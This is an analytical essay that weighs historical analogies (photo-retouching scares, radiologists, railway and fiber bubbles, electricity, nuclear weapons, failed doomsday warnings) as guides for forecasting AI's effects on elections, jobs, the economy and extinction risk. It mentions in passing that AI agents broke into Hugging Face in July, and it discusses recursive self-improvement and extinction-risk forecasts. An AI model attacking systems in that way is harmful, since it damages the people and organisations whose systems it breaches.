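Two past patterns would have given a better forecast. One is the history of similar scares. When photo retouching was new, people feared that it would deceive the public, and a 1912 bill in Congress, which died in the Senate, would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. People worried about AI fakes when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and again before the 2020 election. This history justifies some doubt about the next warning, but it doesn't show how large a fake's effect is. The other pattern is that political advertising has small measured effects on voters. A forecaster in early 2024 who expected deepfakes to move voters about as little as the best-funded persuasion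 usually does would have been close to the truth.

The alarm also did harm. During the 2024 British campaign, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received online abuse. *Don't Panic Yet*, a report from the Knight First Amendment Institute, warns that alarmism about AI and elections could lead to poor policy, reduce trust in democracy and distract from other harms.

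### Wrong answers to voters' questions

Chatbots' mistakes are one of those other harms. Late in the 2024 American campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the election. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were answering election questions, according to *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026).

In November, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14 percent of chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The figure comes from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which put common search queries about 63 close races to seven AI products. More worryingly, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 5.9 percent of the answers could have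 led somebody to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

The chatbots varied widely around the average. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of what NPR reported.

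Chatbots have probably become more accurate since 2024, when Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged Claude inaccurate nearly half the time and three other models more than 60 percent of the time. The two tests used different questions and standards, so their results can't be used to calculate a trend, but States United's *AI and Elections* also found that accuracy was improving. Chatbots even helped against the kind of disinformation people had feared. In tests that Ahmed and colleagues ran at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, although most could not recognize AI-made images, including their own.

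This problem is more like a misprinted voting guide than propaganda. Nobody intends to deceive, and the voter has asked for the truth. The argument about demand and attention doesn't apply here, because the voter wants the information and is paying full attention to the chatbot. Simon and colleagues set such errors aside in 2023, saying that they saw no clear route from the mistakes of well-meaning users to a significant risk for society. They may still be right, since 5.9 percent is a share of answers, not of voters who lost their vote. But anyone who took their article as general reassurance about AI and elections read too much into it.

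### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do the job better within five to ten years (CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls finding the argument compelling. It was plausible because radiologists look at medical images and report what they find, and neural networks had recently become very good at recognizing what is in a picture.

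The ten years are now up, and Hinton was partly right about the technology. Knowable Magazine describes AI that may be more reliable, on average, than a skilled radiologist at interpreting some kinds of image. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, software measures organs, flags abnormalities, and can detect some diseases years before conventional methods do.

Radiologists have still prospered. They earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. *Radiologists aren’t going anywhere*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the Mayo Clinic has 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction.

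None of these figures is conclusive alone. Pay could have risen because students took Hinton's advice and left hospitals short of staff, and the Mayo Clinic, whose radiology department has a 40-person AI team, is not typical. But CNN also found more radiology job openings in 2025 than five years earlier. Hospitals that were replacing radiologists with software would not be trying to hire more of them at such high pay.

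Following the advice to stop training radiologists would have caused a lasting shortage. If radiologists work for 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, a country that trained none for ten years would lose a third of them. It could not replace them quickly, because a new American radiologist needs about nine years of training after college. Training too many would also have been wasteful, but surplus doctors can move to other work more easily than hospitals can fill a shortage.

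### Why hospitals still needed them

In his forecast, Hinton treated a task as if it were a whole job. *Prediction Machines*, by Gans and his co-authors, listed five things that people would keep doing with medical images, at least in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new equipment, and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked. The book did not guarantee that radiologists would be the people doing these things, but its forecast was much closer than Hinton's because it listed what the work involved.

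Even reading images was hard to automate completely. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, points out that software that outperforms a person on average still makes some mistakes a person would not. Somebody has to catch those mistakes, and checking for them takes up part of the time the software was meant to save. The software may also do worse in a new hospital, where the scanners and patients differ from those in its training data. Regulators have to approve diagnostic software, and a hospital that removes the radiologist has to decide who is liable for a missed tumor. These obstacles very likely slowed adoption, though it is hard to say by how much.

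Demand grew at the same time, as the population aged and doctors relied more on imaging. With invented numbers, suppose that software cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 20 percent while the number of scans rises by 30 percent. The total work is then

0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

or 4 percent more than before. The software really does save labor in this example, but the hospital still needs more radiologists. If faster reading makes scans cheaper, doctors may also order more of them.

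Forecasters in 2016 had a better precedent in the medical expert systems of the 1980s, which had saved doctors very little time. That history would have helped them predict what hospitals would do with neural networks, although it misled people who used it to predict the networks' abilities.

Hinton was wrong about whether radiologists would still be needed in 2026, but he could reply that the profession will eventually shrink and that he missed only the date. The number of radiologists isn't enough to test that reply, because rising demand could keep the number up even if software saves labor. Better evidence would be how many hours radiologists spend per scan, and whether hospitals let software report on any type of scan without a radiologist. If the hours fall steadily as the software improves, Hinton was early, but if they stay level even for scans that software reads better than people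 do, he was wrong about more than the date.

His failed forecast is also weaker evidence about today's AI than it seems. The systems he had in mind could only read images, while current models can also draft the report and answer another doctor's questions about it. That removes part of the reason the jobs survived. An American student who enters medical school in 2026 will not finish training as a radiologist until about 2035, and the past ten years are of limited help in predicting how hospitals will use AI by then.

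## Railways, electricity and the dot-com bubble as guides to the AI economy

Radiologists kept their jobs even though the software worked, and economic historians know of many other inventions that worked long before they changed much. People arguing about AI constantly cite two sets of precedents. One is investment booms, such as British railways in the 1840s and the internet in the late 1990s. The other is the slow spread of steam power, electricity and computers.

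People who cite these precedents often merge the claims that the technology works, that it will spread slowly, and that investors will lose money. Someone who calls AI a bubble is talking about investors, but many listeners conclude that AI doesn't work, which the history doesn't support.

### Railways and fiber

Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s was by most measures the biggest technology mania in history, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. It lasted about five years. Odlyzko estimates that the spending, relative to the size of the economy, was equivalent to $4 to $5 trillion in the United States today. Almost all of it came from individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, and the collapse was one of the greatest financial crashes. But the trains ran, and Odlyzko finds it easy to argue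 that the mania benefited the British economy as a whole.

A railway can benefit the country while losing its shareholders money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line costs £1 million to build and earns a profit of £20,000 a year. If investors can get 5 percent elsewhere, they will pay at most £400,000 for the line, so its shareholders have lost 60 percent of their money. But if the line also saves its customers £100,000 a year compared with coaches and canals, the country gains £120,000 a year, an excellent return of 12 percent on the £1 million spent.

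The usual consolation for the railway mania is that it at least left railways behind. Odlyzko and two other historians of bubbles were less optimistic when Harford (2025) put this to them in *Are bubbles good, actually?* One problem is that it compares the mania with having no railways at all, when a fairer comparison would be with slower construction that included the useful lines and left out some of the bad ones.

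Investors do not always lose, either. In an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, share prices also soared and collapsed, but they then recovered, and investors earned more than the market average. A forecaster who uses British railway manias as a reference class therefore has two cases with opposite results.

Telecommunications companies also had a boom in the 1990s, spending over $100 billion on fiber-optic networks from 1998 to 2000, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). WorldCom, one of the largest, had claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Fortune (2025) reports that 85 to 95 percent of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash.

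The difference between those growth rates explains most of the disaster. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by about 12.5 in a year and by nearly 2,000 in three years. Doubling once a year multiplies it by eight in three years and takes 11 years to reach 2,000 times the original level. The companies were right that the internet would need enormous capacity, but a company that had borrowed to meet demand it expected in three years could not wait another eight for customers. Optics & Photonics News' *OSA Centennial Snapshots* credits the advances of that period with laying the groundwork for the global internet, and puts the losses in the trillion-dollar range.

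It is less clear whether the surplus fiber itself was ever useful. According to ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance*, the world's networks eventually used all of it. A 2023 message on the mailing list of NANOG, a group of network operators, suggests instead that much of it stayed unused because better fiber came on the market. The message's writer was asking for solid data, so the question is open. Carriers did, however, pull the better fiber through empty conduits they had buried during the boom. If the message is right, the conduits were a better long-term investment than the original fiber. The AI equivalent of the conduits would be buildings and power connections, which should outlast the chips.

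Odlyzko's most useful finding for a forecaster is that railway investors had trustworthy figures showing that demand would fall short. Internet investors could also have checked WorldCom's claim against measured traffic. In both booms, figures on demand were a better guide than the general resemblance to earlier manias.

### Demand for AI in 2026

AI companies have found customers faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled to a full year) by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, was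 too high.

OpenAI's growth then seems to have slowed. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". A figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, but sources told Axios in October that it included an upward adjustment to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

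Different accounting could mean that the superforecasters did not underestimate revenue after all. Counting partner sales in full raised OpenAI's figure from $50 billion to $70 billion. If it inflated Anthropic's $65 billion by the same proportion, the comparable figure is about $46 billion, and the two companies together were earning about $96 billion. That is still above $90 billion with months to spare, though Anthropic may depend on partners more or less than OpenAI does.

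The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Unlike 1990s fiber, AI has customers, but its investors could still lose money as the railway shareholders did, by paying more for a useful thing than it ever earns. Two flat months at one company are weak evidence of whether they will. FrontierMath scores also stalled for months in 2025 before they climbed again.

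### A bubble forecaster's review

After comparing AI with past booms for almost two years, the investor Paul Kedrosky reviewed the results in November 2026 in *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (Kedrosky, 2026). He groups AI with canals, railways, electrification and fiber, all of which drew more money than anyone could justify and caused massive losses, though the assets were often useful in the long run. His version of the bubble comparison separates the technology's usefulness from investors' returns.

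He adds that one or more of four forces drive most Western bubbles: government, technology, real estate and credit. The fiber boom combined technology and real estate, and the 2008 financial crisis combined government policy and credit. AI has all four, and he thinks only the railways may have had them all before. He expects this combination to speed events up, to let the system as a whole go wrong even when each participant behaves sensibly, and to create so many ways to fail that people will watch the wrong ones.

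Kedrosky admits that he underestimated how intertwined AI would become with government, and how fragile that would make the boom. Government was one of his four forces from the start, but his framing didn't show how much it would matter. He drew the forces from episodes that ended badly, so to learn how dangerous they are, he would also need to count the times they were present and no bubble followed. If a boom can fail in four different ways, almost any trouble will seem to confirm his framing. His claim that events have largely matched his general sense of what would happen is hard to check because it is so general.

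Kedrosky also describes the AI boom as faster and larger than the railways, which is true in absolute terms but was not yet true relative to the economy in 2025. Corporate investment in AI worldwide more than doubled that year to $582 billion, according to a Stanford University figure reported in International Business Times' *AI's Next Infrastructure Question* (2026). Odlyzko's estimate for the railways comes to $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the United States alone. Spending in 2026 may have narrowed the gap.

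### The hype cycle

The research firm Gartner publishes the best-known model of how excitement about a technology rises and falls, the *hype cycle*. In this model, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover gradually to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Gartner tells clients that the method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", so it is a forecasting tool. Gartner also says that a technology often takes three to five years to go through the cycle, but that some "fall off along the way".

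That exception makes the model hard to refute, because a technology that recovers from its trough fits the curve and one that never recovers is said to have fallen off it. An investor can't use the curve to predict whether a technology in the trough will recover, because the curve has the same shape up to that point either way.

Michael Mullany reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts to check their accuracy. He came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", as quoted by the writer David Gerard. He thinks people believe otherwise because they unconsciously remember past predictions as better than they were and because successful technologies are easier to remember. The second bias alone can have a large effect. In an invented example, 100 technologies fall into a trough and 30 recover. Someone who remembers 90 percent of the recoveries and 10 percent of the failures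 will recall 27 recoveries and seven failures, and conclude that 79 percent recover.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Gartner's usual timetable would put chatbots on the plateau between late 2025 and late 2027. The disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025 is a plausible trough. But Gartner's curve plots expectations, and test scores and revenue kept rising while expectations fell. Anyone who predicted a decline in either from the fall in expectations was badly wrong.

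### Factories and electric motors

Historians of technology have firmer evidence on how long the gains take to arrive. They call an invention a *general-purpose technology* if it changes the way many industries work. As Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, steam power was one. A better bread oven would not qualify, because it helps only bakers.

Electricity is the example economists cite most. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove the machines through overhead shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, even if the work called for a different order. The first owners to electrify often replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, so they gained little. The gains came when owners gave machines their own motors, arranged them in the order of the work, and changed how they hired, trained and supervised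 people. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station.

The 40 years come from a single case, so they are not a base rate. The mechanism is more informative because it shows what has to change before a new machine produces gains, and forecasters can check whether those changes are happening.

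### "AI as Normal Technology"

This history is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan. They class AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal despite their enormous effects. They divide progress into four steps: inventing a method, building products with it, individual decisions to use those products, and diffusion through society, which may require new laws and new kinds of organization. Each step has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if the methods improve very quickly.

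Safety is one limit. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Habit is another limit. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study that reported these figures estimated that this use raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it.

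*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, is the most direct reply. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors and legal professionals began using AI without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganize. One study found that 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

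Kapoor and Narayanan answered in September 2025, in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. The gap between 76 percent and 12 percent suggests that the surveys measured different things, and neither figure shows how much AI had changed work.

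The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about AI companies. These companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and can adopt a new model immediately. If AI speeds up AI research, and the resulting models speed it up further (*recursive self-improvement*), the companies could make a lot of progress without any change in hospitals or factories. Dynamos did not design better dynamos, so the history of electricity is no guide to how likely this process is.

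Kapoor and Narayanan think that even self-improving AI would run into limits outside the laboratory, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI is developed. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were founding an organization partly to measure progress towards self-improving AI (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and his coauthors plan to repeat the test with newer models, which is sensible because such results have gone out of date quickly.

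Some readers accept the essay's economic argument but not its reassurance about safety, as Thompson (2026) did in May in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Kapoor and Narayanan defend their views on safety separately, arguing that society can build up its defenses, and they acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. Electricity is therefore a poor guide to threats, because factories had to be redesigned to benefit from it, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not depend on any such change.

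### From more code to more output

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so they offer an early test of the electricity comparison. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

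A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how so much extra code can produce so little extra software. Suppose that writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast, and that testing, design and approval take as long as before. Output then rises to

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.30

times its old level, a gain of 30 percent. I chose the 36 percent to fit the result, so it is not a measurement. But under these assumptions, even instant coding would raise output by only 56 percent, and to gain more a company would have to change the other 64 percent of the work, as factory owners had to change more than the engine.

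Other companies show even less benefit from AI. Linford (2026) reports in *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Revenue per worker is a better test than margins, which are weak evidence because competition can pass the benefits of AI to customers as lower prices. Yet by Stanford's count, 88 percent of organizations were using AI in 2025.

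By October 2026, AI still had no large effects on economic output or employment, as Todd and most other forecasters had expected. Any productivity gains were probably too small to stand out among the many other things that affect growth. AI was assisting with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it saved a quarter of the time on them, labor productivity would be about 1.4 percent higher than without AI, or less than half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's release.

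### Where the comparisons helped

The history of electricity improved forecasts about the wider economy. Someone who used it in 2025 would have expected heavy use of AI, modest gains in output and little change in total employment by late 2026, all of which happened. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, even calls AI adoption boring. But Todd made the same forecast about output and jobs while expecting much faster progress in AI itself, so the forecast's success is only weak evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan over their critics. The two sides disagree much more about the years after AI begins to improve itself, if it ever does.

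Economic comparisons did harm when people used them to predict what AI would be able to do. Kapoor and Narayanan found it strange that interest in their essay surged after the GPT-5 launch, because they argue that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. Readers who took the essay as a forecast that the technology would stall were soon proved wrong.

The dot-com comparison was also a bad guide to AI companies' sales. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days and went bankrupt. Anyone who expected AI companies to have similar trouble finding customers failed to predict most of their revenue growth. This expectation may not explain the superforecasters' low estimate, since Todd does not give their reasons.

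Whether investors will lose money is still unknown. It depends largely on whether AI companies' revenue overtakes their costs before they have to replace the chips they are buying now. Neither the railways nor the fiber networks had to replace their main asset so soon.

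## The atomic bomb and failed doomsday predictions as guides to AI risk

Comparing AI to railways and factories is little help in judging whether it could kill a large part of humanity. People who think it could often compare AI to nuclear weapons, while many who doubt it point to past predictions of catastrophe that failed. Nobody can check either comparison against an outcome yet, so readers have to judge the reasoning behind it.

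### AI as the new atomic bomb

American officials now routinely make the nuclear comparison. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended acquiring advanced AI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

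Scholars also draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this. Their writers point out that both technologies grew out of scientific breakthroughs, can do great good as well as harm, and matter to the balance of power between states. Many also chose nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for a technology that could do harm on a global scale.

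The same works acknowledge large differences between nuclear weapons and AI, and verification is the biggest obstacle to a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles and account for uranium, but an AI model is software, which a developer can copy or change while leaving little for an inspector to find. Many proposals therefore focus on the advanced chips needed to train large models, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make them. One of the works Hatz reviewed notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that anyone can spread a trained model once its files are available. Another, a study of nuclear arms control, is more hopeful and argues that inspectors could manage the problem if they concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods early.

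Another difference is that governments controlled the atomic bomb almost from the start, whereas private companies build AI. Gibbons still sees a useful similarity, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that others may misuse. But a released model does its harm later, through the people who use it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release.

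Finally, a bomb has one use, while the same AI model can write a letter or attack a computer. A government can keep bombs in a few arsenals without depriving anybody of anything, but restricting AI in the same way would deprive people of its harmless uses. For this reason, most of the scholars Hatz read don't regard the competition over AI as an arms race, although they think one could develop over military AI.

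Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite these differences, because writers use it for purposes that don't require a close likeness. Some borrow concepts from nuclear strategists, who described how two countries that could destroy each other would both hold back from attacking. Some AI strategists now propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country refrains from racing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centers. Writers also draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and a similar plan for AI might fail in the same way. Others use the Baruch Plan to broaden the range of policies considered for AI, since governments that once seriously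 discussed giving up control of a technology might do so again.

These are reasonable uses of history, but hardly any are forecasts. A scholar can borrow deterrence theory without learning how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars find that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. But the policy would usually fail because software is easy to copy, which someone could notice without studying nuclear weapons.

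The review's clearest forecast comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project. Ord infers that an AI developer with equally tight security would keep only a short lead over its rivals, so it could not count on having time for safety work at the end. His inference is plausible because rivals have the same motive to spy, but it is based on only one project.

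### A story with a known ending

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) thinks that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is popular because it consoles people. He says that people who are uncertain about the present reach for history and find a story whose reassuring ending usually goes unspoken. In this case, the ending is that governments managed the arms race and the West won the Cold War. His evidence is that people talk about the Manhattan Project more than about Hiroshima. By relying on this story, people risk underestimating how new their situation is.

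Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the Arabic edition of a Financial Times column, adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization. A danger to all of humanity appeared only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, so the nuclear precedent for a risk of human extinction is that decade rather than the Manhattan Project.

Tooze is probably right about officials who want to make a race with China sound both urgent and winnable. But the bomb's history can also alarm people, as memories of the 1918 pandemic did in 1976. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched a well-known history of the bomb for the reasons scientists kept working on something they knew was so dangerous. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned that Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians. They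 added that Germany might be developing one, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon. AI developers make much the same argument about their rivals, and Tallarita concludes that people will very likely build superintelligent AI if it is feasible.

Tooze's argument about money is stronger. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion (in 1990s dollars) on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of this went to private contractors, who worked to keep Washington alarmed. But the Manhattan Project was a government program, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and its developers now depend on Wall Street. Tooze repeats a remark by a colleague, Esteban Actis, that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Actis had written that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would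 bring down the American economy, so nobody has an incentive to slow it.

That goes too far, since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for controls on the pace of AI, although critics suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their companies. Dependence on investors could also slow AI down. If share prices fell far enough, companies might have to cut back even if nobody had decided that AI was dangerous, which could not have happened to the Manhattan Project. The finances of AI affect whether people will act on a warning but have no bearing on whether it is correct.

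### Predictions of doom that failed

The political scientist John Mueller thinks warnings of catastrophe are an old habit. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) starts with the First World War, in which armies used chemical weapons on a large scale. Afterwards a British prime minister said that the next war would wipe out European civilization, but armies almost never used chemical weapons in the Second World War. Soon after that war ended, the novelist H. G. Wells announced that the end of "everything we call life" was near and unavoidable. The diplomat Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought that still more intense wars would follow.

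In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau expected a nuclear world war and wrote, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." But the Cold War ended with hardly a shot fired. By Mueller's account, the alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and as those threats subsided they were left with AI.

Mueller does not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need these:

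1. Well-informed people have often predicted the end of civilization.
2. They have been wrong every time.
3. Warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
4. Therefore, warnings about AI are probably wrong too.

Mueller's examples support the claim that intelligent people can be confidently wrong about doom. But the list contains only failures, so it can't provide a base rate. That would require collecting warnings of great disasters, including the accurate ones. Frisch and Peierls, for example, were right about how many civilians an atomic bomb would kill. Even the prime minister was only partly wrong, because the next war killed tens of millions.

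Four of the failed predictions also concerned much the same danger, so their failures are not four independent pieces of evidence. Grew, Toynbee and Morgenthau all warned of another great war, as did *The Fate of the Earth*, a 1982 bestseller that Mueller also cites.

A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. Mueller endorses a New York Times editorial's claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why no nuclear war happened, some people must have taken the danger seriously, and the peaceful outcome does not prove that they were foolish. Morgenthau was still wrong to say that nothing could be done.

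Mueller jokes that if humanity survives the next ten years, people who gave it a 10 percent chance of extinction will be able to say they were 90 percent right. The joke has a serious point, because ten years of survival would hardly count against such a forecast. Suppose somebody is evenly split between a forecaster who puts the risk at 10 percent a decade and one who puts it at 0.1 percent. After one decade without extinction, the weight on the lower figure rises from 50 percent to only

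(0.5 × 0.999) ÷ (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%

If both risks stayed constant, the weight would reach 95 percent only after about 280 years of survival, so survival alone is a very slow way to learn which forecaster is right.

### What a clean record can prove

The record has a deeper problem when the predicted disaster is extinction, because nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Suppose humanity had faced ten dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Its chance of surviving them all would have been 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The survivors would find no extinction in their history, just as they would if each danger had carried only a 0.1 percent chance.

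Some philosophers think survival is no evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed anything else. Others reply that it is some evidence that the dangers were small, because survival was more likely in the safer world (99 percent) than in the more dangerous one (35 percent).

Either way, this answer to Mueller is more limited than it seems. A third world war would probably have left survivors to record it, so its absence is evidence about the forecasts of Grew and Toynbee. If humanity had often come close to extinction, we would also expect records of many disasters that killed a large share of the population but left survivors, and such disasters are rare.

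Mueller's third premise, that AI belongs with the earlier dangers, is more doubtful. A base rate of zero is evidence about the causes that were present while the record built up. Nobody has lived alongside machines more capable than people, so the record is weak evidence about what such machines would do. No single bomb had destroyed a city before 1945. Yet in 1904, as Tallarita recounts, the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy in atoms "could destroy the earth if he chose". With no precedent, he reasoned from the physics of radium. Mueller could answer that nobody has destroyed the earth, but Soddy was right that an atomic weapon was possible, and a forecaster who relied on the base rate would have missed it.

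Even at face value, zero occurrences don't imply a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance that something will happen next time as

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* trials. If the trials are six failed warnings, the estimate for the seventh is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5 percent. But if the trials are the roughly 3,000 centuries for which human beings have existed, the estimate for the next century is 1 ÷ 3,002, or about 0.03 percent. Both figures come from a record with no extinctions in it, and they differ by a factor of almost 400 because somebody chose to count warnings in one case and centuries in the other.

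### Estimates without a record

With so little evidence available, researchers have asked people for estimates. The 2022 tournament that covered AI test scores also asked about extinction, which it defined as the human population falling below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing this by 2100, and the median domain expert gave it 3 percent. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that a quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less.

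The participants then had four months to change each other's minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much. They say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. This fits their finding that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. It explains why people were stubborn, but it doesn't show which of them were right.

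Recruitment may account for part of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that readers quoted in comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The wording of a question also strongly affects the answers of people who have not thought about it before. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, which is likely, but this was an opinion rather than a measurement.

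The participants' forecasting records do not settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions with known answers and found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any long-run risk. The domain experts, who gave the higher estimate of the danger, predicted AI test scores more accurately than the superforecasters. Only four of the 38 questions concerned AI test results, which is too few to rule out a link between skill at forecasting AI and a particular view of its dangers.

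The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The worried group lowered its median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, raised theirs from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

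Both groups also thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. These different reference classes explain much of the difference between the two forecasts.

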